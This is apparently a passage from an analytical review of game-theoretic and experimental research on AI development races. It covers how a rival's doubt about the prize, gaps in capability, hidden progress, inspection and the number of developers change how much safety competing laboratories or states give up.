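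*Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* (March and Sahm, 2016) studied rivals who differed in ability. The 192 participants in Munich bought lottery tickets for a prize. In some sessions, everyone received one ticket per point spent, and in others one member of each pair received two per point. The theory predicts that both members of an unequal pair will spend 11% less than equal rivals do. A convinced side eases off by the same percentage when its rival's valuation halves.

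| Average points spent | Prize of 200 | Prize of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 60.3 | 260.3 |
| Weaker member of an unequal pair | 54.0 | 191.2 |
| Stronger member of an unequal pair | 58.7 | 259.0 |

The weaker participants spent 10% less for the small prize and 27% less for the large one, while the stronger ones barely changed their spending. March and Sahm suggest that stronger participants feel they deserve to win and spend more to avoid disappointment. That would weaken the argument that a convinced developer will relax, but the estimates for the stronger participants are so imprecise that they are also compatible with an 11% fall. March and Sahm also cite an experiment in which both sides eased off once one had a four-to-one advantage.

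Brookins and colleagues come closest to comparing equal and unequal valuations with the same average. They recruited 176 students in South Carolina for contests in which one player moved first. In one version, both players valued the prize at 500 points. In another, a computer drew each player's valuation at random between 100 and 900 and showed both players both valuations. Over the last 15 of 30 rounds, pairs with equal valuations spent an average of 459 points in total, and pairs with unequal valuations spent 451. The theory predicts 250 and 228. Unequal valuations reduced spending by about 2%, compared with a predicted 9%, and both groups spent almost twice the predicted amount.

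Overspending of this kind is common in contest experiments. It shrinks with practice (the pairs with equal valuations had spent 806 points over the first 15 rounds), but developers racing to build the first powerful AI will not get 15 practice rounds. Brookins and colleagues found that first movers tended to spend half of their own valuation. A developer that did this would not ease off when its rival lost interest. Overall, the experiments support the idea that the less interested or weaker side holds back, but provide much less evidence that the other side then eases off too.

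### Who pays for cutting corners

The main objection to applying these results to AI safety is that cutting corners works differently from effort in a contest. Both sides in a contest give up what they put in, whoever wins. Much of the spending in an AI race is like this, because a developer that buys chips and hires researchers has spent the money even if it comes second. But in the basic model, a team's corner-cutting does harm only if that team wins, and a disaster then harms its rival just as much. A team that doubts the value of the prize and will probably lose therefore has little to gain from being careful.

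The table below shows how much this matters by varying who bears the cost of effort in the Tullock contest. The first row repeats the standard version. In the second, each side bears the cost of its own effort only if it wins. In the third, both sides bear the cost of the winner's effort, as they would in a shared disaster. The last two rows are new calculations using the same steps as before.

| Who bears the cost | 1 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 4 and 4 |
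|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each side, for its own effort | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.64 and 0.16 | 0.63 and 0.63 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Only the winner | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.93 and 0.41 | 0.83 and 0.83 | 1.33 and 1.33 |
| Both sides, for the winner's effort | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.38 and 0.90 | 1.25 and 1.25 | 2.00 and 2.00 |

The convinced side lowers its effort by about a third in every row when its rival's valuation falls from 4 to 1. A rise in the rival's valuation from 1 to 4 discourages the doubting side only in the first row. In the other two, the doubting side raises its effort, from 0.33 to 0.41 and from 0.50 to 0.90. In the third row, it cares little about the prize but has a strong reason to compete because it would suffer from the convinced side's recklessness. The indifferent team in the basic model gave up some of its safety against a convinced rival for the same reason.

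As a result, unequal valuations help less. Compared with equal valuations of 2.5, they reduce total effort by 36% in the first row, 19% in the second and 9% in the third.

Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, study a related problem in which effort changes the prize's value. In one of their examples, an attacker and a defender fight over a territory that the attack damages. Suppose the territory is worth 1 to both sides and each unit of effort lowers a side's payoff by 1. If the attack does no damage, both make an average effort of 0.5 and each wins half the time. If each unit of attack destroys 1 unit of the territory's value, their formulas give an average effort of 0.19 for the attacker and 0.31 for the defender, and the attacker wins only 31% of the time. The attacker holds back because attacking damages the prize, much as a developer that expects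 to win holds back because of the risk of a disaster.

The same method applies to two sides that value the prize at 4 and 1, where each side damages only its own winnings. If each side bears the full cost of its effort whether it wins or loses, the convinced side's average effort is 0.5, as before. If half the cost falls only on the winner, that average rises to 0.61, and it approaches 1 as the rest of the cost shifts to the winner too. The convinced side's own valuation still makes no difference, but its rival's weak interest then restrains it only half as much.

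Predicting who will be discouraged is harder when a rival's effort can damage the prize. Betto and Thomas give an example in which two players value the prize equally, but one has lower costs at every level of effort that either would choose. That player expects a gain and its rival expects none when effort does no damage, but enough damage reverses their positions. This happens because the player with higher total costs can add to an already large effort at a lower extra cost, and its large efforts make the prize much less attractive to the other player.

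Even these auctions don't model a shared disaster, because losers pay only for their own efforts and not for any damage the winner causes.

### Rivals that are far apart in capability

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races with public and private information and found that a large gap in capability can also make a race safer. Corner-cutting has the same kind of downside in their model as in the basic model, so their result answers the objection above. Giving up a little safety raises a side's chance of winning at a rate of m times the product of both sides' chances, where m measures how decisive a small lead is. This product, which also appeared in the Tullock contest, shrinks as the race becomes one-sided.

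If p₂ is side 2's chance of winning, side 1 stops cutting its safety where

s₁ − (1 − e)s₂ = 1/(m × p₂),

unless it is already fully safe. Side 2's condition is the same with the sides exchanged. The table extends the earlier example of a leader with an advantage of 0.2 to other gaps in capability, again with e = 0.8 on both sides and the same decisiveness (m = 10).

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety level | Laggard's safety level | Chance that the leader wins | Chance of disaster |
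|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 67% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 82% | 47% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 95% | 3% |

Almost all the improvement comes from the leader. The laggard would have given up in an ordinary contest, but here its safety level hardly changes, even when it has only a 5% chance of winning, because its carelessness harms it only in the rare cases where it wins.

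Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of capability gaps with historical cases. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States prioritised its delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but were unwilling to risk a race with states far ahead of them. The second case is weak evidence about corner-cutting because states have other reasons not to build nuclear weapons. Countries that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty receive civilian nuclear technology and avoid retaliation, and a state has to pay for a weapons programme even if it fails.

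In the table, a careless laggard does little harm only because its AI rarely runs. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's conduct affects the risk, for example because both sides run dangerous tests. Each side then benefits less from its own care. In a race where nobody knows anyone's capability, both sides choose safety levels 20% lower if the loser's safety level counts for a quarter of the total and e is 0.8. A careless loser is even more dangerous in Polborn's model, where every developer ends up with a working product.

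## How far a leader slows once nobody is chasing it

If the doubting side gives up altogether, the remaining team in the basic model is completely safe, because speed is only useful there for beating a rival. But a real developer earns more from better technology even without a competitor, and it would rather have the money sooner. Working out how far such a developer slows down requires a model in which technology is valuable without a race.

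### Where a lone firm stops

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology at the same fixed speed until each decides to stop for good, so slowing down means stopping earlier. A firm's profits grow with its own technology and shrink as its rival's improves. Development risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once development stops.

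Take a firm whose rival is out of the way. At technology level t, its profits are π(t) per unit of time and the hazard is λ(t). If it develops for a moment longer, all its future profits rise at the proportional rate π′(t)/π(t), but it risks losing all of them at the rate λ(t). So it goes on as long as the first number is larger, and stops where

π′(t)/π(t) = λ(t).

This condition does not depend on how impatient the firm is. The firm keeps earning its current profits while it develops, and both the possible gain and the possible loss lie in the future, so discounting shrinks them equally.

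In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If the firm's profits grow at a rate of 0.3, it stops when the hazard reaches 0.3, at a technology level of 1.0. By then it has run a 22% chance of disaster. Multiplying its profits by ten at every level of technology doesn't change where it stops, because their growth rate stays the same. But if its profits grow at a rate of 0.6 instead, it continues to a technology level of 2.7 and runs a 63% chance of disaster.

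A stronger belief in the prize can have a large effect on a lone developer or none, depending on what else the developer has to lose. Suppose it values the world carrying on as usual as much as it values its initial profits. The proportional gain from developing is then only 0.15 at the start, below the hazard of 0.2, so it never begins. If it comes to believe that the profits are ten times larger, and nothing else changes, it develops to 0.8 and runs an 18% chance of disaster. The effect of the prize depends on its size relative to what a disaster would destroy, as with enmity (e) in the basic model.

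A larger market can even make a lone firm stop earlier. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology lowers the cost of making a product, and the rival's technology stays at its starting level. When the highest price any buyer would pay rises from 5 to 8, the firm's stopping point falls from 0.51 to 0.11. The firm already has comfortable profit margins, so cutting costs further raises its profit by a smaller proportion.

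### What the rival leaves behind

The firms may also compete for market share. Suppose a lead of one unit of technology gives a firm 73% of the market. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, the proportional gain from developing is then 0.3 plus the rival's current market share. A leader far ahead of its rival has few customers left to win, so it stops sooner than a firm whose rival is level with it. The table applies the formula to rivals that stop at different points.

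| What the rival does | Where the leader stops | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Has no product at all | 1.0 | 22% |
| Sells its first product but never improves it | 1.9 | 44% |
| Stops developing at 1 | 2.3 | 54% |
| Stops developing at 2 | 2.8 | 64% |
| Keeps level until both stop | 3.5 | 78% |

The second row is the lower bound on how far any race in this market goes. It shows where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. No race ends earlier, because the last firm still developing has a rival that is level with it or behind, and a more advanced rival can only increase that firm's gain from continuing. The last row is the upper bound if each firm immediately sees the other stop.

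The leader becomes much safer when its rival drops out early, but less so when the rival drops out late. Even in the second row, the leader accepts a 44% chance of losing everything to roughly triple its profits. The leader considers only its own lost profits when it weighs the risk of disaster. A government or firm that also counted the harm to the public would stop sooner.

### Letting the laggard catch up

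In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) at every moment, so a firm can resume after a pause. Safety research moves a safety threshold forward at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Otherwise, the hazard depends on how far the more advanced firm is past it. Systems already past the threshold remain dangerous during a pause until the threshold catches up with them.

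In one equilibrium of this model, called pacing, the laggard develops at full speed. The leader advances to a chosen distance above the threshold, possibly zero, then pauses until the threshold or the laggard catches up. Once the firms are level with each other and with the threshold, both advance at speed g and face no further danger. If they start too far above the threshold, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

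The leader gives up its lead only because it expects the laggard to hold back later. In one example, the leader starts on the threshold with the laggard slightly behind. If the laggard would keep racing after catching up, slowing down is worth 0.3396 to the leader and racing immediately is worth 0.3448, in units of the leader's initial profit rate, so the leader races. This fits statements by several laboratory leaders that they would slow down if their rivals did too.

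Whether pacing can last depends on the hazard. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's development lowers them. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, there are three cases:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep up permanent pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing are equilibria.
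- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Multiplying all profits by a constant again leaves both boundaries unchanged. A higher α raises them, so the technology has to be more dangerous before the firms hold back.

Suppose the doubting side leaves the race for good. The leader's profits grow at the full rate α when it develops alone, so it paces only if the hazard is at least (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. At a hazard of 0.9, two active firms could have paced together, but a lone leader races because its payoff is 0.53 from racing and 0.50 from keeping to the threshold. Two active firms have less to gain from racing because each one's progress reduces the other's profits. Each can also respond to the other's restraint by holding back too, which a firm that has left for good can't do.

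This calculation is new, but it uses a step from Fudenberg and Koh's argument. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, racing is a firm's best choice against any fixed path of development by its rival, including no development. The result also depends on their profit formula, in which a leader's progress multiplies its profits by the same factor regardless of its rival's position. The leader's incentive to develop therefore stays the same when its rival drops out, whereas in the market-share example the leader then had fewer customers to win. So the claim that a leader slows down when its rival loses interest also requires assuming that the gain from progress shrinks as the rival falls behind.

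### How long a lone laboratory would take

The earlier comparison of 18 months with 69 comes from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three laboratories choose what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. More capability research brings the final system sooner but leaves less time to learn how to make it safe. The calculation has four steps.

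1. Gan sets the pace. A laboratory that spends half its computing power on this research and 5% on safety finishes in 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory that spends less on research is slower, but not in proportion.
2. Gan sets the danger. The full-speed path carries a 75% chance of disaster, and a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would lower it to 40%. These two figures determine how much each month of safety research helps.
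3. Each laboratory compares the danger that one more month would remove with what the month would cost it. Gan calls the smallest reduction that makes the delay worthwhile a hurdle, and measures it as a fall in cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the whole period.
4. Gan chooses how strongly an early finish improves the odds of winning so that racing laboratories do spend half their computing power on research. A one-year head start then multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.

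The racing hurdle has three parts. The laboratories discount the future by 0.25% a month. Each one counts only a third of the danger that its own research adds, which triples this to 0.75%. The chance of taking the prize from a rival adds another 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3%. Changing one part at a time gives these results:

| Who decides, and what they count | Hurdle per month | Share spent on research | Months to finish | Chance of disaster |
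|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| The same, but each counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Three laboratories, with no contest for the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

(The 37 months come from putting Gan's research share into the formula for finishing dates.)

By Gan's formula, a lone laboratory takes 69 months, as in the last row. It bears all the danger it creates and has no rival to take the prize from, so its only reason to hurry is its discount rate. The size of the prize doesn't affect its pace either, because whatever pace it chooses, it multiplies the same prize by its chance of surviving to collect it.

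The first row is an input, since Gan chose the model's other values to produce it. The 75% comes from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for American regulation. The same example supplied the 18 months, the 40% and the number of laboratories. Gan also assumes the discount rate, the research share and the size of the prize relative to each laboratory's other interests. If full speed carried a 25% chance of disaster instead of 75%, a common rule would still lower it to about 4%, but merely ending the contest would lower it only to about 10%. A lone laboratory would then take about 48 months.

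The calculation also depends on safety research progressing during the extra time. If Gan removes that effect, each month of delay only adds exposure to a dangerous system, and laboratories would not slow down at all, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

### Impatience for the benefits

A lone laboratory may still hurry because it wants the benefits soon. Gan's model represents this impatience with a discount rate. A lone laboratory's hurdle equals its monthly discount rate, so the rows of the table also show how it would behave at different levels of impatience. At 0.75% a month, it finishes in 55 months with a 12% chance of disaster. At 2.75%, it finishes in 37 months with a 33% chance. At 8.3%, it would move as fast as three racing laboratories. At that rate, a benefit loses half its value if it is delayed by about eight months. Ordinary interest rates reflect far less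 impatience than this, but a firm running out of money or a government about to lose office might be that impatient.

In *Racing to Ruin*, impatience drops out of the stopping rule because stopping ends the danger. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after development has stopped, for example because the firm keeps running the system. A firm then stops where

π′(t)/π(t) = λ′(t)/(r + λ(t)),

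where r is the discount rate and λ′(t) is how fast the hazard is rising. In the example with profits growing at 0.3, a firm with r = 0.1 stops at 1.0 and one with r = 0.2 continues to 2.7. At r = 0.05, it doesn't start at all. A severe hazard that has stopped rising gives the firm no reason to stop, since it will face the same danger either way.

Impatience also matters in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where existing systems stay dangerous during a pause. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard grows as the leader gets further above the threshold, a higher discount rate makes pacing harder to sustain, because impatient firms care less about the greater dangers that come later in a race. The discount rate does not affect whether pacing or racing is an equilibrium if the hazard is constant above the threshold.

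### A rival that may return

A side that stops racing because it doubts the prize can change its mind and start again. *Racing to Ruin* rules this out by making every stop permanent. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume, the threat of resuming might lead to either earlier stops or longer races.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time a leader has if its rival starts again. The follower in this model is six months behind. At first, about 81% of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and the rest from its own research. The supply of ideas from the leader runs out as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted.

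If both sides pause, the gap between their systems stays the same, but their computing power keeps growing. A follower that resumes after a 12-month pause catches up in 8.6 months, and one that resumes after 24 months catches up in 5.7. A leader that wants to stay ahead has less time to react the longer the pause lasts, even though its visible lead hasn't changed. Halving the rate at which ideas spread would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and didn't need its ideas would catch up in 4.4 months.

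The leader can slow down much less if the rival never stopped. If the leader moves at the pace a common rule would set without a foreign rival, the follower overtakes it after about 13.6 months. At the slowest constant pace that keeps the leader ahead until it finishes, the chance of disaster worldwide is 72%. At the best constant pace that keeps it ahead, with safety spending unchanged, the chance is 57%, and more than half of that risk comes from the follower's system. The 69-month pace could therefore be too slow for a leader whose rival might return, even during months when nobody else is developing anything.

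A leader that is overtaken for a while can still win. In Gan's calibration, a follower that secretly advances throughout a 36-month pause passes the halted leader, but the leader restarts and still finishes first, in month 39.6. A leader that cares only about finishing first could therefore safely wait longer than one that believes even a temporary lead would be decisive. The leader with that belief may be less willing to slow down, because it sees more danger in a rival rejoining the race.

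### Progress hidden from view

A leader can respond to its rival's loss of interest only if the leader knows about it. Gan's model of laboratories leaves out this response because each laboratory sets one research share for the whole period. Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers include it.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. A leader that would stop on hearing the news keeps developing until the news arrives, so a longer delay takes the technology further. Very slow news can also prevent either firm from stopping first. In an example where both firms would be better off if they stopped together immediately, racing forever becomes an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 units of time on average.

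The outcome is worse when each firm thinks the other may be the kind that never stops. If news takes two units of time on average and each firm sees less than about a 9% chance that the other would ever stop, the only equilibrium is for both to race until disaster. With immediate news, the threshold is still about 5%. Two firms that would both like to stop can therefore race to disaster because each doubts that the other would stop.

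Faster news can keep firms from stopping, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and see. If each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other would stop, they can stop together when news takes 2.5 units of time on average, but not when it takes 2. Stopping together becomes possible again only when the average delay falls below about 0.6.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models a different kind of secrecy, in which firms see each other's systems only on release, a fixed lag after they are built. A firm that stops pacing can build up a lead during the lag. In the earlier example, with boundaries of 0.5 and 1, Fudenberg and Koh's condition for firms to keep pacing allows a lag about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. At hazards above 1, firms can keep pacing with any lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worth the lead.

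Gan calculates how much inspection would deter a country from secretly resuming development during a pause. At the start, inspectors need about a 32% chance of discovering it within the 12 months that the follower needs to catch up. As that time shrinks, they must be able to discover it faster, which costs more. After month 18.9, inspection costs more than either country gains from the pause. That date depends on payoffs and inspection costs that Gan chose for illustration, and halving the inspection costs moves it to month 31.8.

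### Other rivals at home

When a foreign state loses interest in the prize, the leading country's own companies may still be racing one another. Fudenberg and Koh's formal results cover two firms, although they note that the upper bound in *Racing to Ruin* also holds for more. In Gan's model, with a prize of the same size, the work takes 28 months with two laboratories and 18 months with three, and the chance of disaster is 53% and 75% respectively. Most of the slowdown comes when the last rival leaves. These figures assume that the total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on how many laboratories there are.

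A laboratory may also stay in the race but hold back. Gan finds that a small step of this kind leads the others to slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2),

where Π is the prize, B is what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins, and N is the number of laboratories. When one of them holds back, the others become more likely to win, which gives them more to lose in a disaster and a reason to slow down. But with three or more laboratories, it also brings each remaining one's chance of winning closer to one half, where extra speed changes the odds most. The first effect is stronger if the prize is large enough.

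With two laboratories, the right-hand side is zero, so the other one always slows down. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times B, and with four, only if it is more than eight times B. Gan's scenario has three laboratories and a prize of exactly three times B, so the others don't respond to a very small cut, though they do respond to a large one. If one laboratory cuts its research to the 0.06% that a common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of disaster then falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three.

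The foreign rival's departure has even less effect if the laboratories at home keep competing with one another. In Gan's two-country scenario, the chance of disaster is 80% when both countries develop at full speed and still 75% without the foreign programme. It falls to 6% only if the remaining laboratories also stop competing. Even then, an organisation may keep going for reasons these models leave out, as the American atomic bomb project did after Germany had fallen behind.

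## How the most convinced side can set the risk for everyone

A rival that doubts the prize gives the convinced side room to slow down only if that rival competes less. In the models so far, the rival competes less because competing has a downside, such as spending money in a contest or a greater chance that its own AI fails in the basic model. If keeping up has no downside, the doubting side has no reason to hold back, and the danger can depend entirely on the developer that most wants to win.

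### A limit that nobody can see

In Polborn's model, each developer decides how loosely to restrict its AI, for example how much the system may do without human approval. A looser system is a stronger product, but a system looser than some unknown limit destroys everyone. Every developer ends up with a working product, so the chance of disaster depends only on the loosest system. If there is no disaster, the developers compete for a prize, which looser systems are more likely to win.

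A disaster is worth −1 to each developer, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and winning is worth v, which can differ between developers. In the basic model, this corresponds to an enmity of e = v/(1 + v), so enmity is 0.09 when v is 0.1 and 0.33 when v is 0.5.

Polborn finds the equilibrium in two steps.

- Suppose one developer's system is more restricted than its loosest rival's. Loosening it to the rival's level improves the developer's chance of winning and adds no danger, because the rival's system already sets the danger. The developer will do this however little it values the prize, so all developers end up at the same level.
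- Now suppose they are level and one considers going further. The chance of disaster would rise by the same amount whoever did it, but the better chance of winning is worth most to the developer with the highest v. If that developer doesn't want to go further, nobody does. Its v alone therefore determines which common levels can last.

In Polborn's worked example, the chance of disaster rises in proportion to the looseness of the loosest system. A number α measures how strongly looseness affects who wins. When α is 3, a system 10% looser than its only rival wins 57% of the time. For two developers, the lowest chance of disaster that can last is

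αv/(αv + 2v + 4),

where v belongs to the more convinced of the two. The table uses α = 3.

| The two developers' values of v | Lowest chance of disaster that can last |
|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 16% |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 23% |

In this model, the risk is 7% when both developers are doubtful and 23% when one or both are convinced, so it doesn't fall if only one of two convinced developers starts to doubt. In the basic model, the race always became safer when one of two convinced developers lost interest. Unequal values of v are also more dangerous here than equal values with the same average.

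These are the lowest risks that can last, but higher ones can last too. Having no restrictions at all is also an equilibrium, because no developer gains from restricting its own system while its rival's stays unrestricted. Two doubting developers could therefore get stuck at 23%, although Polborn cites an argument that players in such games will naturally settle on the best equilibrium. If either developer is convinced, no equilibrium has a risk below 23%.

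The result can be dangerous even when nobody cares much about the prize. If α is 30, a system 10% looser than its rival wins 95% of the time. Two developers with a v of 0.1 then run at least a 42% chance of disaster, although each would accept at most a 9% chance of disaster to win rather than let its rival win safely.

### Why the doubting side keeps up

The discouragement effect disappears in this model because the doubting side adds no danger by matching a system that the convinced side has already built. Even a slight interest in winning is therefore enough to make it keep up. The convinced side always has a rival level with it, so it can never ease off.

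Polborn also considers what happens if a stronger system costs money to build. Developers that value the prize about equally still choose equally strong systems, but one that values it much less may choose a weaker one. Which version fits better depends on how developers cut corners. A sceptical company might buy fewer chips than its rival and still drop the same tests, because dropping a test saves money.

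The doubting side would do better to leave the race if it could commit to staying out. When the convinced side values the prize at 0.5, the doubting side values it at 0.1, and α = 3, the doubting side's expected payoff from keeping up is −0.19. If it gave up its product for good and the convinced side knew this, the convinced side could win with an almost completely restricted system. The doubting side's payoff would rise to about 0, and the convinced side's would rise from −0.04 to about 0.5. An announcement alone wouldn't achieve this, because once the convinced side had a product of any strength, the doubting side could return with an equally loose one at no extra risk.

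### More developers, and more chances of a very convinced one

Adding rivals makes developers less reckless in Polborn's model, because pushing ahead is then less likely to change who wins, while a disaster is just as bad for each developer. The size of the effect depends on which moves the analysis allows. Polborn's formula for the example covers only small steps, but with many rivals a developer may gain by jumping well ahead of them. The figures below allow jumps of any size, as Polborn's general condition requires, and assume that the keenest developer has a v of 0.1.

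| Number of developers | Lowest risk, α = 3 | Lowest risk, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |

For five developers and α = 30, the formula alone would give 32%. But at that level, any of the five could gain by making its system 6% looser than the others. Adding rivals still reduces the risk in this example, but by less than the formula suggests.

The comparison also holds the highest v fixed. If two developers have v values of 0.5 and 0.1, the risk is 23% when α is 3. Adding a third developer with a v of 0.1 lowers the risk to 22%, but adding one with a v of 1 raises it to 33%. Each new entrant slightly weakens the incentive to push ahead, but may also be more convinced than anyone already in the race.

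This second effect is related to the unilateralist's curse, a term that Tan traces to a 2016 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues. The curse arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgement. The action then goes ahead even if only the most optimistic of them misjudges it. Suppose that a reckless step would be a mistake, but each developer has a 16% chance of overestimating the prize enough to take it. With five developers whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one takes it is 58%. Real developers read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so their errors are probably correlated, which would make the chance lower than 58%.

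The curse is also a reason to distrust the convinced side's estimate. If developers start with similar evidence and make random errors, the one with the highest estimate of the prize is more likely than the others to have overestimated it. In Polborn's model, that developer's estimate determines the risk for all of them.

Gan reaches a different conclusion about the number of laboratories. As it rises from two to three to four, each laboratory's monthly hurdle for accepting a delay rises from 5.0% to 8.3% to 10.6%. With four, every laboratory puts all the computing power it can into making AI more capable, and the chance of disaster is 81%. One reason is that Gan keeps the industry's total danger fixed at any given research share, so each laboratory accounts for less of it when there are more laboratories.

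Gan also models a race in which each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger. Competitive pressure is then greatest with three laboratories and falls slightly with a fourth and fifth. Total danger still rises with each added laboratory, up to the five Gan calculates, because each is another possible source of disaster. In Polborn's model, a second system that is equally loose adds no danger, because either both are safe or both are over the limit. Adding developers is therefore more worrying if each system could fail in its own way than if all would fail for the same reason.

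### Racing for a prize that isn't worth the risk

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose more than it gains from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people at most or all intellectual tasks. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a disaster would harm a firm whether or not it was in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

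For example, suppose the winner's AI will fail 40% of the time, whoever wins. A firm values a safe win at 1, a rival's safe win at 0 and a disaster at −2. Winning is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 to the firm, so it would prefer that nobody built the system. But a rival's win is worth −0.8, so the firm is still 0.6 better off winning than losing. A doubting firm that values a safe win at only 0.1, but otherwise has the same values, is 0.06 better off winning. It will race too if racing costs it less than that.

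The economists' summary of their results covers the number of firms and their resources, but not firms that value the prize differently. Its result on resources still bears on a doubting firm's choices. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. According to UChicago Harris, more resources can help when there are few competitors, because firms can then spend more on safety as well as speed.

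UChicago Harris also reports that if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too. A firm that doubts the value of the prize would find this commitment easier to make than a convinced firm would, because it expects to give up less by losing the race. But competitors may not always slow down, because in Gan's model their response depends on the size of the prize and the number of laboratories.

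### When each side can only race or hold back

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each either develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by giving up safety work. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. Coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B, so A − B is the prize gap. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

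Accelerating against a rival that holds back adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to a country's expected payoff and subtracts c. If the rival has already accelerated, the country gains the same amount by accelerating but loses nothing more, because both countries will lose c anyway. Abraham and colleagues therefore find that a country always wants to accelerate if it expects its rival to do so.

The paper assumes that both countries have the same payoffs and perceptions, and leaves differences to future work. To see what happens when beliefs differ, suppose x = 0.2, c = 10, and the prize gap is 50 for the convinced side and 10 for the doubting side. A safe second place counts as a payoff of zero.

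| Who accelerates | Convinced side's payoff | Doubting side's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25 | 5 |
| Only the convinced side | 30 | −8 |
| Only the doubting side | 0 | −2 |
| Both | 15 | −5 |

The convinced side accelerates whatever its rival does. Accelerating gives it 30 rather than 25 if the rival holds back, and 15 rather than 0 if the rival accelerates. In general, a side does this when its prize gap is larger than c/(0.5 − x), which is about 33 in this example. The doubting side would hold back if its rival did, but it accelerates once the convinced side has. The outcome is the same as if both were convinced.

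Both sides would have been better off holding back. The convinced side gets 15 instead of 25 because it accelerates but cannot make the doubting side stay behind.

The more convinced side might hold back if it expected the doubting side to notice and respond. Abraham and colleagues analyse a repeated version in which AGI may arrive in any round. In one strategy, each country holds back until the other accelerates, then accelerates for good. If the countries earn nothing before AGI arrives, this strategy can keep both at the normal pace when c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B) times the chance that AGI arrives in a given round.

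The convinced side holds back if the chance of arrival is below 67% with a prize gap of 50, or below 17% with a gap of 200. The doubting side would hold back at any chance of arrival, so the convinced side's belief again decides the outcome. A round can represent the time one side takes to notice the other's acceleration and match it. If each side can detect the other's acceleration sooner, the agreement can hold even when the convinced side believes more strongly in the prize.

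In the pause-or-race model of Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on whether the winner paused or raced. Pausing still helps when the rival races, because the pausing state might win. A state with an e below about 0.10 therefore keeps pausing even when its rival races, whereas in the model of Abraham and colleagues it would always follow its rival.

The upper threshold, above which a state races whatever its rival does, was about 0.39 for equally capable states. It equals 0.193 divided by the chance that the state would lose if both paused. A leader with a capability advantage of 0.1 has a 27% chance of losing, so its threshold rises to 0.72. With an advantage of 0.2, its chance of losing is 12% and the threshold is above 1, so even a leader that thinks second place is as bad as a disaster would pause if its rival did.

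The thresholds also depend on how reliably a small advantage wins the race. Roussel and colleagues plot a second case with twice as much technological uncertainty, in which racing improves a state's chances less. For equally capable states, the upper threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.57. A convinced state with an e of 0.5 would therefore break a joint pause in the first case but not in the second.

### When to deploy a system that might fail

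The race can also be about when to deploy a nearly finished system. In Tan's model, waiting allows more safety research, but a rival may deploy first and take the whole prize. Deploying costs I, a safe win is worth V, and a disaster causes both sides a loss of D. The safety level at deployment is s.

- The side that deploys expects sV − (1 − s)D − I.
- The side that lets its rival deploy expects −(1 − s)D.
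- The difference is sV − I. The expected cost of a disaster cancels out because both sides bear it either way.

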